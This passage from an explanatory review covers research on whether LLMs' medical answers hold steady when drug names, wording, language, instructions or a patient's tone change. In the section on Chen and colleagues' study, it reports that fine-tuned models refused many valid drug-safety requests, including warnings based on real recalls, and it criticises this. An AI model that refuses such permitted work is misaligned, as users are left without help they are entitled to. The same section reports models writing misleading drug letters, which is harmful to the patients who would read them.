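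A search for the exam questions in Dolma, a public collection of training text containing 3.1 trillion tokens (words or word pieces), found matching eight-token sequences for 99.2% of MedQA's test questions and 34.1% of MedMCQA's. If memorised questions caused the drop in accuracy, it should have been larger on MedQA, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.4 points on MedQA and 5.4 on MedMCQA.

Gallifant and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the overlap explains why MedMCQA suffered more. This could be true if the models had seen the MedQA questions so often that they recognised them even with a different drug name, but the researchers' own check makes that doubtful. OLMo-1.7-7B, a model trained only on Dolma, scored 31.2% on MedQA with either set of names, and guessing among four options would score 25%. A model that had memorised the answers would have done far better. The search was also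 a loose test of memorisation, since a stock phrase such as "which of the following is the most likely" is already eight words long.

Models with extra medical training provide better evidence for memorisation. The standard Llama-3-8B scored 60% on the original questions and 53% with brand names. One version with extra medical training scored 85% and 70%. The training added 25 points on the original wording but only 17 on the altered wording, so some of the improvement depended on the original names. The model could have memorised the questions, or its medical training text could have mostly used generic names.

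Brand names are much rarer than generic names in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A brand name may appear often enough for a model to match it to the generic name, but too rarely for the model to connect it reliably with side effects, interactions and doses. This would explain how a model could pass the matching test and still lose accuracy on the exams.

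Generic names also contain clues to a drug's class. The World Health Organization standardises their endings, so "-cillin" marks a penicillin antibiotic. Pharmacists learn to recognise these endings. The brand name "Zoloft" has no such ending. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used invented drug names to test how far LLMs rely on endings. "Dimicillin" has a meaningless stem and a real ending, while "dimiglimto" is meaningless throughout. Many of the ten models treated names like "dimicillin" as real drugs of the class the ending suggested.

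For real drugs, the researchers calculated how much of a model's recognition came from the ending alone. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct definition, the score for ampicillin is

$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p(\text{dimicillin}) - p(\text{dimiglimto})}{p(\text{ampicillin}) - p(\text{dimiglimto})}$$

averaged over ten sets of invented names. With probabilities of 0.8 for dimicillin, 0.1 for dimiglimto and 0.9 for ampicillin, the score would be 0.7 divided by 0.8, or about 0.88. The ending was the main clue for 206 of 653 drugs in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and for 120 in another, OLMo-3-7B. In OLMo, the reliance on endings was somewhat stronger for drugs that were rarer in its training text. This sometimes led to errors even with generic names: OLMo attributed the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant, to antazoline, an antihistamine. *Do "New Snow Tablets"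 Contain Snow?* (2025) reports a related fault with Chinese medicines, whose ingredients LLMs tend to infer from the product's name.

Replacing "ampicillin" with a brand name therefore removes a real hint. The patient's treatment is the same, so a wrong answer is still an error, but losing the hint could lower accuracy even if the model had not memorised any questions.

New questions can separate these explanations from memorisation. Gao and colleagues wrote 3,168 questions about drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2024, with one version using brand names and another using generic names. GPT-4o scored 77.3% with generic names. No LLM working without outside tools scored above 73.0% with brand names, so GPT-4o lost at least 4 points on questions it is very unlikely to have memorised. The generic name of a new drug usually appears in trial reports for years before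 the brand name reaches the market, so the rarity of brand names and their missing endings could both explain this loss.

Gao and colleagues' own system, TxAgent, scored 93.6% with brand names and 93.7% with generic names. It is a small LLM that looks up drugs in sources such as FDA labels, where either name leads to the same record. The researchers also wrote the questions from FDA labels, which probably raised both scores but doesn't explain why they were so close.

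Memorisation probably contributes to the drop in RABBITS, particularly in models with extra medical training, but the results on new drugs show that a drop can occur without it. A stronger experiment would use only new questions and compare common brand names with rare ones. If rarity were the cause, the rare brands should produce more flips.

### Newer models

RABBITS tested models that companies have since replaced. By April 2026, the best scores on the unaltered MedQA had reached about 96%, with o1, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview almost level, according to Vals AI's *MedQA*. Vals AI, which compares models, has stopped testing new ones on this test because scores have little room to rise. Nobody appears to have published results for GPT 5.1 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on the RABBITS questions, so the 4-point drop does not show how they would score.

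Related tests suggest that simple synonyms now have little effect. Alkaeed reports that medical LLMs generally tolerate them. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), replacing professional terms with everyday ones lowered the average accuracy of several small models from 63.4% to 61.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding false content lowered it to 56.2%. Neither test measures the effect of brand names separately, and these are often rarer than everyday medical words.

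*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found in an audit of mental health advice that LLMs also use brand names more often when the question comes from a patient than from a clinician. Among answers that mentioned sertraline, 16.5% of those to clinicians included "Zoloft", compared with 35.3% of those to patients. For Vyvanse, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the shares were 67.1% and 85.0%. A brand name in a question could likewise lead a model to answer as if a patient were writing. It would then be reasonable for the model to give a simpler explanation, but not to change its advice about which drugs are safe together.

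Some drug names look alike but refer to different drugs, so a tester also needs tests in which the AI's output must change when one name replaces the other. Global Health NOW's *Why do prescription drugs have such crazy names* (2024) gives the example of Lamisil, which treats fungal infections, and Lamictal, which treats epilepsy.

### Requests that set one name against the other

A patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is acetaminophen might ask an LLM why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The honest reply is that they are the same drug. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would give this reply, using 50 drugs from the RABBITS list that ranged from very common to rare. They asked five LLMs to write a persuasive letter telling people that a drug had new side effects and that they should take it under its other name instead.

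When the request warned against the brand name, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama-3-8B wrote it for 47. Llama-3-70B refused most often, but only 21 times. All five models could match the names almost perfectly when asked directly, so these failures, like many of the RABBITS errors, came from not applying an equivalence the models had learned.

Changing the instructions helped the stronger models. Chen and colleagues told the models that they could refuse and asked them to first recall how the two names were related. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then refused 47 of the 50 requests and explained why. Under the same instructions, Llama-3-8B often refused without giving the correct reason.

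The researchers also trained GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 examples of good refusals. On cancer drugs outside those examples, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama-3-8B's from 30% to 99%. Both models also became more likely to refuse reasonable requests. Out of 20 valid requests, half based on real FDA safety recalls, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 and Llama-3-8B only 12. Chen and colleagues regard this as a successful balance, but it leaves many valid requests unfulfilled. A contaminated batch can make one manufacturer's tablets dangerous while another's remain safe, and a model that treats every claimed difference between two names for a drug as false could refuse to help write the warning.

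## Medical exam questions rewritten without changing their meaning

Replacing "sertraline" with "Zoloft" changes one word of an exam question. Two doctors describing the same patient usually differ far more, in their choice of words, the order of the facts and how they phrase the question. To test changes of this size, Alkaeed and colleagues had an LLM rewrite whole exam questions, then checked that each new version kept the original meaning.

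The study used 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, a set about clinical diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, rewrote each question in ten ways, one for each kind of rewrite in the table below, producing 2,000 candidates. The five answer options and their order stayed the same.

| Kind of rewrite | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Expanding an abbreviation | "MI" / "myocardial infarction" |
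| Abbreviating | "blood pressure" / "BP" |
| Clinical to lay language | "dyspnoea" / "shortness of breath" |
| Lay to clinical language | "itching" / "pruritus" |
| Reordering a sentence | "He has had a fever since Monday" / "Since Monday, he has had a fever" |
| Active to passive voice | "A nurse gave him oxygen" / "He was given oxygen by a nurse" |
| Reframing the question | "What is the most likely diagnosis?" / "Which condition best explains these findings?" |
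| Changing the documentation style | "The patient is a 60-year-old man who has a cough" / "60M with cough" |
| Changing the format | A paragraph / a list of findings |
| Trimming redundancy | "He is afebrile and has no fever" / "He is afebrile" |

### Checking that a rewrite keeps its meaning

If a rewrite alters a clinical fact, the correct answer may change too, and the test would then count a correct response as a flip. GPT-4o-mini was told not to alter any facts, but LLMs do not always follow instructions.

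Researchers often check rewrites with a similarity score. A program turns each text into an embedding, and then compares the two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when both lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. Texts about the same subject tend to score highly even if they make opposite claims, such as "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain". A change in timing, from "had a stroke last week" to "had a stroke ten years ago", or in severity, from "mild asthma" to "severe asthma", could also pass.

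Alkaeed's other 2026 paper shows how rewriting can change a question's meaning. Its program replaced each medical term with the candidate whose embedding was closest. This is probably how "auscultation" became "stethoscope", since the two words often appear together. The paper lists its reliance on similarity scores as a major limitation. It also concludes that the accuracy of older models, such as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when sentence structure changed, but those figures match the share of valid responses in its results and probably do not measure correct answers.

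For the 200 rewritten questions, Alkaeed and colleagues used entailment instead. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The patient has severe chest pain" entails "the patient has chest pain", but the reverse does not hold, because the pain could be mild. A check in both directions would therefore reject a rewrite that dropped "severe", which a check only from the original to the rewrite would accept.

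A natural language inference model is trained to make this judgement. It takes two texts and gives probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If $e(p \to p')$ is the probability that the original question $p$ entails the rewrite $p'$, a rewrite passed only if

$$e(p \to p') \geq 0.85 \quad\text{and}\quad e(p' \to p) \geq 0.85$$

The probability of contradiction also had to stay below a limit in both directions. For the chest pain example, a model might give 0.97 in the first direction and 0.10 in the second, so the rewrite would fail.

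Alkaeed and colleagues ran three such models and kept a rewrite if at least two accepted it. Only one of the three had trained on clinical notes, so the two general models could outvote it. Of the 2,000 candidates, 1,776 passed. Two LLMs, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then judged these rewrites and rejected 23. A clinician reviewed the same rewrites without seeing the LLMs' verdicts and rejected 15. The clinician then re-examined the 23 and reinstated eight, which left 1,761.

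The entailment models removed 224 candidates, which the clinician did not review, and all later checks removed only 15. Entailment models are more likely to reject a rewrite that changes a lot of text, so they may have discarded valid rewrites that were the most likely to cause flips, which would make the flip rates too low. A single clinician could also have missed altered facts, which would make the rates too high.

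### Three measures of stability

Alkaeed and colleagues call a question's flip rate its Meaning-Preserving Variation Sensitivity (MVS). A model's MVS is the average over all questions. The models chose the most probable option rather than sampling at random, so run-to-run variation cannot explain the flips.

Confidence variation measures how far the model's confidence changes, even if its answer stays the same. Confidence here is the probability of the chosen option, after scaling the probabilities of all five options to add up to 1. If $C(p)$ is the confidence on the original and $V(p)$ is the set of rewrites, then

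$$\Delta C(p)=\frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p'\in V(p)}\left|C(p)-C(p')\right|$$

Worst-Case Instability (WCI) records whether any rewrite changes the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Let $s$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Across the original and all its rewrites,

$$\text{WCI}(p)=\max s-\min s$$

A question scores 1 if the model answered some versions of it correctly and others incorrectly, and 0 otherwise. A model's WCI is the percentage of questions that score 1.

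Suppose a question has eight rewrites and the correct answer is B. The model answers B to the original with a confidence of 0.70. It also answers B to seven of the rewrites, with confidences of 0.72, 0.68, 0.66, 0.74, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.73. It answers D to the eighth, with a confidence of 0.52.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MVS | 1 flip in 8 rewrites | 0.125 |
| Confidence variation | (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.18) / 8 | 0.04 |
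| WCI | 1 − 0 | 1 |

If the correct answer were A, the model would be wrong on every version. The MVS would still be 0.125, but the WCI would be 0, so a model can get a low WCI by being consistently wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, had the lowest WCI of all 16 models on MedQA, at 15%. It answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

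### Unstable questions behind a low average

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an MVS of 0.07 on DiagnosisQA, the lowest of any model on that set, meaning that on average 93% of rewrites left its answer unchanged. Its WCI was 20.2%, meaning that the wording determined whether the model was right on about one question in five. That percentage corresponds to 20 of 99 questions, as one of the 100 questions probably had no usable rewrites.

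Most questions were stable under every rewording, and the flips were concentrated in a few questions that often flipped several times. Each question had about nine rewrites, so if every rewrite had the same 7% chance of causing a flip, about 47% of the questions would have had at least one. WCI ignores changes from one wrong answer to another, but this can explain only a small part of the difference because the model answered 80% of the original questions correctly.

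A patient submits only one wording, so MVS is closer than WCI to the chance that a different wording would have changed the answer. WCI never falls as testers add more rewrites, and it's more useful for finding cases in which a model's knowledge is fragile. None of the three measures shows whether the rewrites made answers better or worse. If a model had memorised the original questions, for example, rewriting them should turn more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but the measures would count both kinds of change in the same way.

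Part of Llama's instability came from compression. To save memory, the researchers stored each of the model's parameters in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. When they repeated the test at 16 bits, MVS fell from 0.07 to 0.03 and WCI fell from 20.2% to 12.1%. Compression did not always increase instability. Qwen2.5-7B's WCI on MedQA was lower at 4 bits (18%) than at 16 (25%). A clinic that runs a model on its own computers may well compress it, so the 4-bit results are still relevant, but they do not apply to the uncompressed model.

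Across all 16 models at 4-bit precision, MVS ranged from 0.07 to 0.17 and WCI from 15% to 37%. Most models were less stable on MedQA, where they also made more mistakes.

### Which changes disturbed the answers most

Reframing the question was consistently among the most disruptive rewrites. Changing clinical language to lay language also caused many flips, especially on MedQA. Expanding or shortening abbreviations and switching from active to passive voice caused relatively few. *PSF-Med* found a similar pattern in questions about medical images, where reframing caused the most flips and simple word swaps the fewest.

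The lay-language result is the most worrying for patients, who rarely write in clinical terms. It is also the result most likely to include answers that changed because the rewording altered the facts, since everyday terms are often less precise.

The low rate for abbreviations may be partly an artefact. Swapping one abbreviation changes only a few tokens, while reframing can change an entire sentence, and the researchers did not compare rewrites of equal length. GPT-4o-mini was also allowed to leave a question unchanged if it could not safely apply a rewrite, which would happen whenever a question contained nothing to abbreviate. The researchers had the program retry up to three times when a version was identical to the original, but any unchanged versions that still got through could not have caused a flip.

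In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of damaging health terms and damaging other words. They misspelled some words, removed others and replaced others with similar-sounding words. When they damaged only a little of the text, performance generally fell further as the share of medical words among the damaged ones rose. With heavier damage, the choice of words made little difference.

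These edits often changed the meaning, so the results do not measure sensitivity to wording alone. In one example, an LLM had to categorise a summary of research on gallbladder cancer. It chose "neoplasm" (an abnormal growth such as a tumour), but the dataset's official answer was "digestive system disease". After the researchers damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the official answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that removing a distraction had helped it. But gallbladder cancer is a neoplasm, so the first answer was medically sound. The model changed it because the text no longer clearly mentioned cancer, so the apparent improvement reflected a loss of information.

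### Medical models against general ones

Alkaeed and colleagues tested whether extra training on medical text makes a model better at handling medical synonyms. They used seven pairs of models, each with a general model and a medical model of the same family and size, and compared each pair on both question sets, for 14 comparisons in total.

Only one of the 14 differences in MVS was statistically significant. On MedQA, MedQwen2.5-7B's MVS was 0.05 higher than Qwen2.5-7B's, so the medical model was less stable. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance of at least one significant result when there are no real differences.

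The table shows four of the pairs on MedQA. In each cell, the general model comes first and the medical model second. The accuracy figures are for the original questions at 4 bits.

| Pair | Accuracy (%) | WCI at 4 bits (%) | WCI at 16 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B / MedQwen2.5-7B | 49 / 52 | 18 / 32 | 25 / 29 |
| Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 56 / 72 | 32 / 37 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B / MedLLaMA3-8B | 66 / 51 | 26 / 29 | 26 / 25 |
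| Mistral-7B / BioMistral-7B | 38 / 36 | 27 / 28 | 25 / 27 |

All four medical models look less stable than their general counterparts at 4-bit precision, but most of the difference disappears at 16-bit. The gap between the two Qwen2.5 models shrinks from 14 percentage points to 4, although the medical version's MVS is still about twice the general version's.

Qwen3-8B-Biomedical scored 16 percentage points higher than the general version on MedQA, but its answers were no more stable when the questions were reworded. Medical training can also lower accuracy. MediChat-LLaMA3-8B answered 59% of the DiagnosisQA questions correctly, compared with 80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Alkaeed and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have erased some of the model's general reasoning ability.

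Medical models did worse in *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test that found them less consistent than GPT-4o-mini and large open-weight general models. Differences in size may explain part of this. The matched pairs give a fairer estimate of the effect of medical training itself, which appears to be small and unpredictable.

### Confidence as a warning

Unstable answers would be less dangerous if users could recognize them from the model's confidence. In the tests by Alkaeed and colleagues, average confidence variation was only 0.04 to 0.09, and the models whose answers flipped most often were not reliably those whose confidence changed most.

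The definition of confidence helps explain this. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.45 and option B 0.44. After a rewrite, it gives A 0.44 and B 0.45. The answer has changed, but the confidence is 0.45 both times, so the confidence variation is zero.

High confidence was not good evidence of accuracy. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-3B had an average confidence of 0.90 but answered 40% of the questions correctly. Across all 16 models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA. With so few models, chance could produce either figure.

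These results compare the averages of different models, but a doctor would want to know whether a model's low confidence on a particular case means that rewording the question could change the answer. It plausibly does, because another option can more easily become the most probable when the top two start close together. The gap between the top two probabilities would probably be a better warning than the top probability alone. Testing this would require comparing individual questions within one model.

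### Larger models and a change of language

All 16 models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. They had to choose an option without first writing out any reasoning. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore present their results as a measure of the models' basic sensitivity to wording, before any technique is used to stabilise the answers. They plan to test leading models and models that reason.

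Exam questions also supply all the relevant facts at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask for. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) came closer to practice by making models request information from the records of real patients at an American hospital. Alkaeed and colleagues cite it as evidence that phrasing and the order of information affected performance. The models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

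Translation is a more extreme rewrite because it replaces almost every word but keeps the clinical facts. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave six LLMs 30 vignettes in English and Polish. Professional translators used back-translation, translating the text into the other language and back again to reveal changes in meaning. The vignettes had never been public, so memorisation could not have favoured either version.

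Each model had to propose three diagnoses, give evidence for and against each, choose further tests, name a final diagnosis and decide whether the patient needed hospital care. Two doctors independently marked the responses out of 24, and a third settled the largest disagreements.

| Model | English score minus Polish score | Correct final diagnosis, English / Polish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | 96.7 / 89.7 |
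| Bielik-11B | 0.35 | 56.7 / 46.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 2.78 | 63.3 / 50.0 |
| Meditron3-70B | 4.57 | 70.0 / 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.97 | 79.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.73 | 80.0 / 75.0 |

Four of the six models scored significantly higher in English. These four have about 70 billion parameters, roughly nine times as many as the largest models in the exam test, so size alone does not make a model stable. Two of them, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3, are medical models, and their medical training did not prevent the gap either. GPT-5 and Bielik, a Polish model, scored about the same in both languages.

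Most of the loss was in the reasoning and the choice of tests. Qwen2.5 lost more than a quarter of the available marks in Polish, but its share of correct final diagnoses fell by only five percentage points. A multiple-choice exam records only the final answer, so it would not have shown most of this difference.

GPT-5's equal totals are encouraging but do not show that it gave the same advice in both languages, because a better response to one patient can cancel out a worse response to another. All six models, including GPT-5, made more correct final diagnoses in English, though with only 30 patients, none of these differences was statistically significant on its own. GPT-5's triage decisions were correct for 93.1% of patients in English and 86.7% in Polish, a difference that could also be due to chance. The true difference in its total score could plausibly be about two points in either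 direction.

Most LLMs were trained on much less Polish text than English, so a drop in accuracy in Polish does not have quite the same cause as a changed answer between two English wordings. The difference does not matter to a Polish patient, because the clinical facts are identical and any worse advice is an error.

### Rewording the instructions

A hospital's software normally sends an LLM the patient's details and instructions about what to do with them. The exam test mainly reworded the patient's details. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, kept those details fixed and reworded the instructions.

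Harada tested three models, with roughly 12 to 21 billion parameters, on six invented emergencies, such as pneumonia developing into sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each emergency had three stages, and at every stage the models had to assign probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions. Harada compared a neutral instruction with 20 variants that changed, for example, its punctuation, politeness, urgency or attitude to risk.

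The comparison used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and increases as they diverge. A change in probabilities from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40% gives a distance of roughly 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the base of the logarithm. The results below are averages for models given no extra instructions to keep them stable.

| Model | Distance for diagnoses | Distance for actions | Top action changed at the last stage (%) |
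|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.151 | 0.196 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.253 | 0.359 | 47.1 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.157 | 0.328 | 58.4 |

The recommended actions changed more than the diagnoses in all three models. If this holds more widely, tests of diagnosis alone underestimate how much rewording could affect a patient's care. Harada suggests that a model can reach a stable diagnosis and still be uncertain about what to do next.

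The design of the test may also have exaggerated the difference. A patient with sepsis may need antibiotics, fluids and oxygen at once, so dividing 100% between them is artificial. If all three are necessary, changing which one ranks first may not affect the patient. Gemma's figure is especially hard to interpret because, by the last stage, only 39% of its responses gave the highest probability to the action they named as first choice.

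Some variants also gave the models a good reason to change their advice, such as an instruction to avoid missing a severe illness, which should lead to more cautious action. Politeness and punctuation should have no effect, but a politeness marker was the most disruptive variant for gpt-oss in one set of runs. The models drew their tokens partly at random, so even this result needs a baseline, but Harada does not report how much the answers varied across the three runs of each instruction.

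The distance was greater at the last stage than at the first for every model. Each model saw its own earlier answers as the case progressed, so an early difference could carry over into later decisions. An exam question has only one stage, so it cannot be used to measure this effect. Harada did not assess whether any of the advice was correct, and warns against reading the results as evidence of clinical errors.

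### Newer models and hospital notes

The findings on small models may not apply to the leading systems of 2026. In Chandak and colleagues' clinical dilemmas, paraphrasing had little effect on three much newer models, including GPT-5.2.

In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026) had GPT-5.2 read 100 real notes about patients with multiple sclerosis and decide whether each note showed any of 17 problems, such as weakness, falls or ataxia (poor coordination). They compared its decisions with a reference set from two human readers, a pre-medical student and a senior neurologist. The two readers agreed on about 90% of the decisions, and the neurologist settled the rest.

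To check for sensitivity to wording, the researchers shortened or lengthened the instructions and the definitions of the 17 problems. They measured the results by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model misses problems or reports ones that aren't there. The score was 0.590 with long instructions and 0.609 with short ones, and 0.601 with long definitions and 0.633 with short ones. Changing only the temperature moved the score between 0.590 and 0.638, so wording had no more effect than temperature. But the check covered only ten notes, and it compared overall scores without counting answers that flipped.

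The full set of notes offers indirect evidence about the effect of the notes' own wording. Doctors describe the same problem in many ways, and one may write that a patient is "clumsy on finger-to-nose testing" without mentioning ataxia. Averaged over the 17 problems, GPT-5.2 found 92% of the cases in the reference set. Three programs that match phrases against a medical dictionary found between 59% and 76%, although their developers had designed them for a more detailed task. GPT-5.2 therefore handled varied descriptions well, but the comparison cannot provide a flip rate because no two notes described the same patient in different words.

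GPT-5.2 also reported 83 problems that were absent from the reference set. Hier and colleagues judged that 45 of these were probably real problems that the human readers had missed. In another 16, the model had misread negation or symptoms that had gone away. For example, it recorded ataxia from the phrase "No ataxia". These misreadings made up only about 1% of the 1,700 decisions, but a test that uses only meaning-preserving rewrites is not designed to catch them.

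## Typing errors, tone and gender in patient messages

Patients write their own messages, often in a hurry or while frightened, whereas professionals write exam questions and hospital notes. Some health care facilities already use LLMs to triage patient messages, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether typing errors, emotional language or a change in the patient's stated gender alter the advice an LLM gives.

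The researchers used 147 real health questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs and 61 messages from fictional cancer patients, whose medical summaries GPT-4 had written. They excluded conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

Four models replied to the messages: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, the smaller Llama-3-8B, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The team instructed each one to act as a doctor and recommend treatment in its own words. Llama-3-8B then extracted the answers to the team's three triage questions from each reply: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or referral.

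### One message in ten versions

One of the fictional patients is a 51-year-old woman with melanoma, a skin cancer, who started immunotherapy a month ago. She has a new rash and asks whether it is a side effect or something else to worry about.

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Original | "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days." |
| Gender swapped | Her record describes a "51-year-old male", and "she" becomes "he" |
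| Gender removed | Her record describes a "51-year-old individual", and "she" becomes "they" |
| Uncertain | "I think I've developed a rash", and later "I'm not sure" |
| Colourful | "Oh god, I've developed a rash" |
| Exclamation marks | "over the past few days!" |
| Typing errors | "over the pastV feWw days" |
| Extra spaces | "dev eloped" |
| Lower case | "i've developed a rash" |
| Upper case | "I'VE DEVELOPED A RASH" |

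Llama-3-8B made the changes to gender and tone. A simple program made the other five, for example by inserting or replacing letters at a randomly chosen 3% of positions.

Uncertain language represents patients with health anxiety, and colourful language represents patients who express themselves dramatically. Typing errors and extra spaces represent people who are less comfortable with technology or have limited English, but they imitate both groups poorly. People usually hit a neighbouring key or spell a word as it sounds, and they rarely produce errors such as "pastV". Someone with limited English is more likely to choose the wrong word or tense, and none of the nine alterations includes such mistakes. The random errors better imitate faulty software, which the researchers also wanted to test.

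### How often the advice changed

The first three columns of figures show how often each alteration changed the advice, averaged over the four models. The last column counts only harmful changes, in which a model switched to telling a patient to manage at home when clinicians had recommended more care. All figures are percentage points above the corresponding rate when the same model received the original message again.

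| Alteration | Manage at home | Visit a clinic | Use a resource | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
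| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Upper case | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Colourful language had the largest effect on all three questions. The order of the smaller effects is unreliable because their margins of error overlap. The paper gives the average for managing at home as 7.3 points, but the nine figures in that column average 7.7.

Typing errors changed the advice about as often as exclamation marks did. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) attributes LLMs' tolerance of messy text partly to tokenisers that split words into fragments and partly to the surrounding context. A model can probably use both to interpret "feWw". The results for exclamation marks and capitals suggest that a model's advice can change even when every word is readable.

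The evidence for harmful changes comes from a small number of patients. The researchers had clinicians' answers for 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the Reddit posts, or about 137 messages. The average increase of 4.1 percentage points in wrong advice to manage at home is therefore about five or six messages each time a model answers the set. Overall accuracy did not change, so about as many other answers must have changed from wrong to right.

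### What the figures count

The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the same message could produce different answers. The researchers measured this variation by submitting the original messages repeatedly, then subtracted it. The 12.9 points for colourful language therefore exclude chance variation, but they may include the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

News reports misstated the main result. MIT News described a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions", and Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* repeated the claim. The paper's figure counts changes in both directions, including patients whom a model first told to stay at home and then told to seek care. Changes towards managing at home rose by an average of 4.6 points, a figure that does not subtract changes in the other direction. The researchers wrote that they wanted to show that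 responses change, not that they reliably change in one direction.

The number of messages is also unclear. The two filtered sets add up to 208, but the paper gives a total of 225. Its count of 6,750 responses per model matches 225 messages in ten versions, each run three times, whereas 208 messages would give 6,240. The paper does not explain the 17 extra messages, though they are too few to matter much. Medical Economics described the responses as "more than 6,700 clinical scenarios", which makes the sample sound about 30 times larger than it was.

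An appendix raises a more serious doubt. The researchers repeated the test at temperature zero and therefore assumed a baseline of 0%, but their table lists a baseline of 24%. For managing at home, it gives 24.2% for upper case, 25.5% for colourful language and 32.5% for swapped gender. If the 24% is a real baseline, colourful language added only 1.5 points. If the baseline is zero, upper case changed almost as many answers as colourful language did. Neither reading matches the main results, so the appendix cannot confirm them.

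### Rewrites that added information

The colourful versions of the cancer messages and records averaged 132 words, compared with 115 for the originals. A few exclamations could account for the difference, but an LLM told to make a patient sound emotional may also invent things for the patient to say.

The same team's next study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), again used Llama-3-8B to rewrite messages, with nearly the same instructions. The Reddit posts grew from an average of 164 words to 237 in the colourful versions and 264 in the uncertain ones.

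One of the cancer patients, a 58-year-old woman on chemotherapy, nearly fainted when she got out of bed and asks what she can do to feel better. In the uncertain version, she also suggests that low blood pressure may be the cause, says it could be nothing, and asks whether to drink some water. In the colourful version, she asks whether she should go to the emergency room. The uncertain version adds a mild explanation for her symptoms, and the colourful version suggests an answer to the question the model must decide. A doctor could reasonably respond differently to the two.

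The figures for tone therefore reflect both sensitivity to wording and reactions to new content. Exclamation marks, typing errors, spaces and capitals cannot add a symptom, so their effects of 5 to 7 points on home care are better evidence that wording alone can change the advice.

### Women and men

In the first study, the gap between women and men was clearest for clinic visits. Under most alterations, the models changed their advice on visits more often for women than for men, and were more likely to wrongly stop recommending a visit to women. Advice about managing at home changed more for men in several versions, but the models were still more likely to wrongly tell women to stay home. With extra spaces in the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

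If half of the 137 messages with clinicians' answers came from women, 7% of those women would be about five patients. The women and men also had different illnesses, which could explain some of the gap. Swapping the gender avoids this problem because the same patient appears as both a woman and a man. The swap changed home-care advice by 7.8 points, only one point more than exclamation marks did.

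Even swapping the patient's gender can add clinically relevant information to a message. If a young man with lower abdominal pain becomes a young woman, a pregnancy test becomes a sensible recommendation, although the original message never mentioned pregnancy. A patient with melanoma and a rash, however, should get the same advice regardless of gender.

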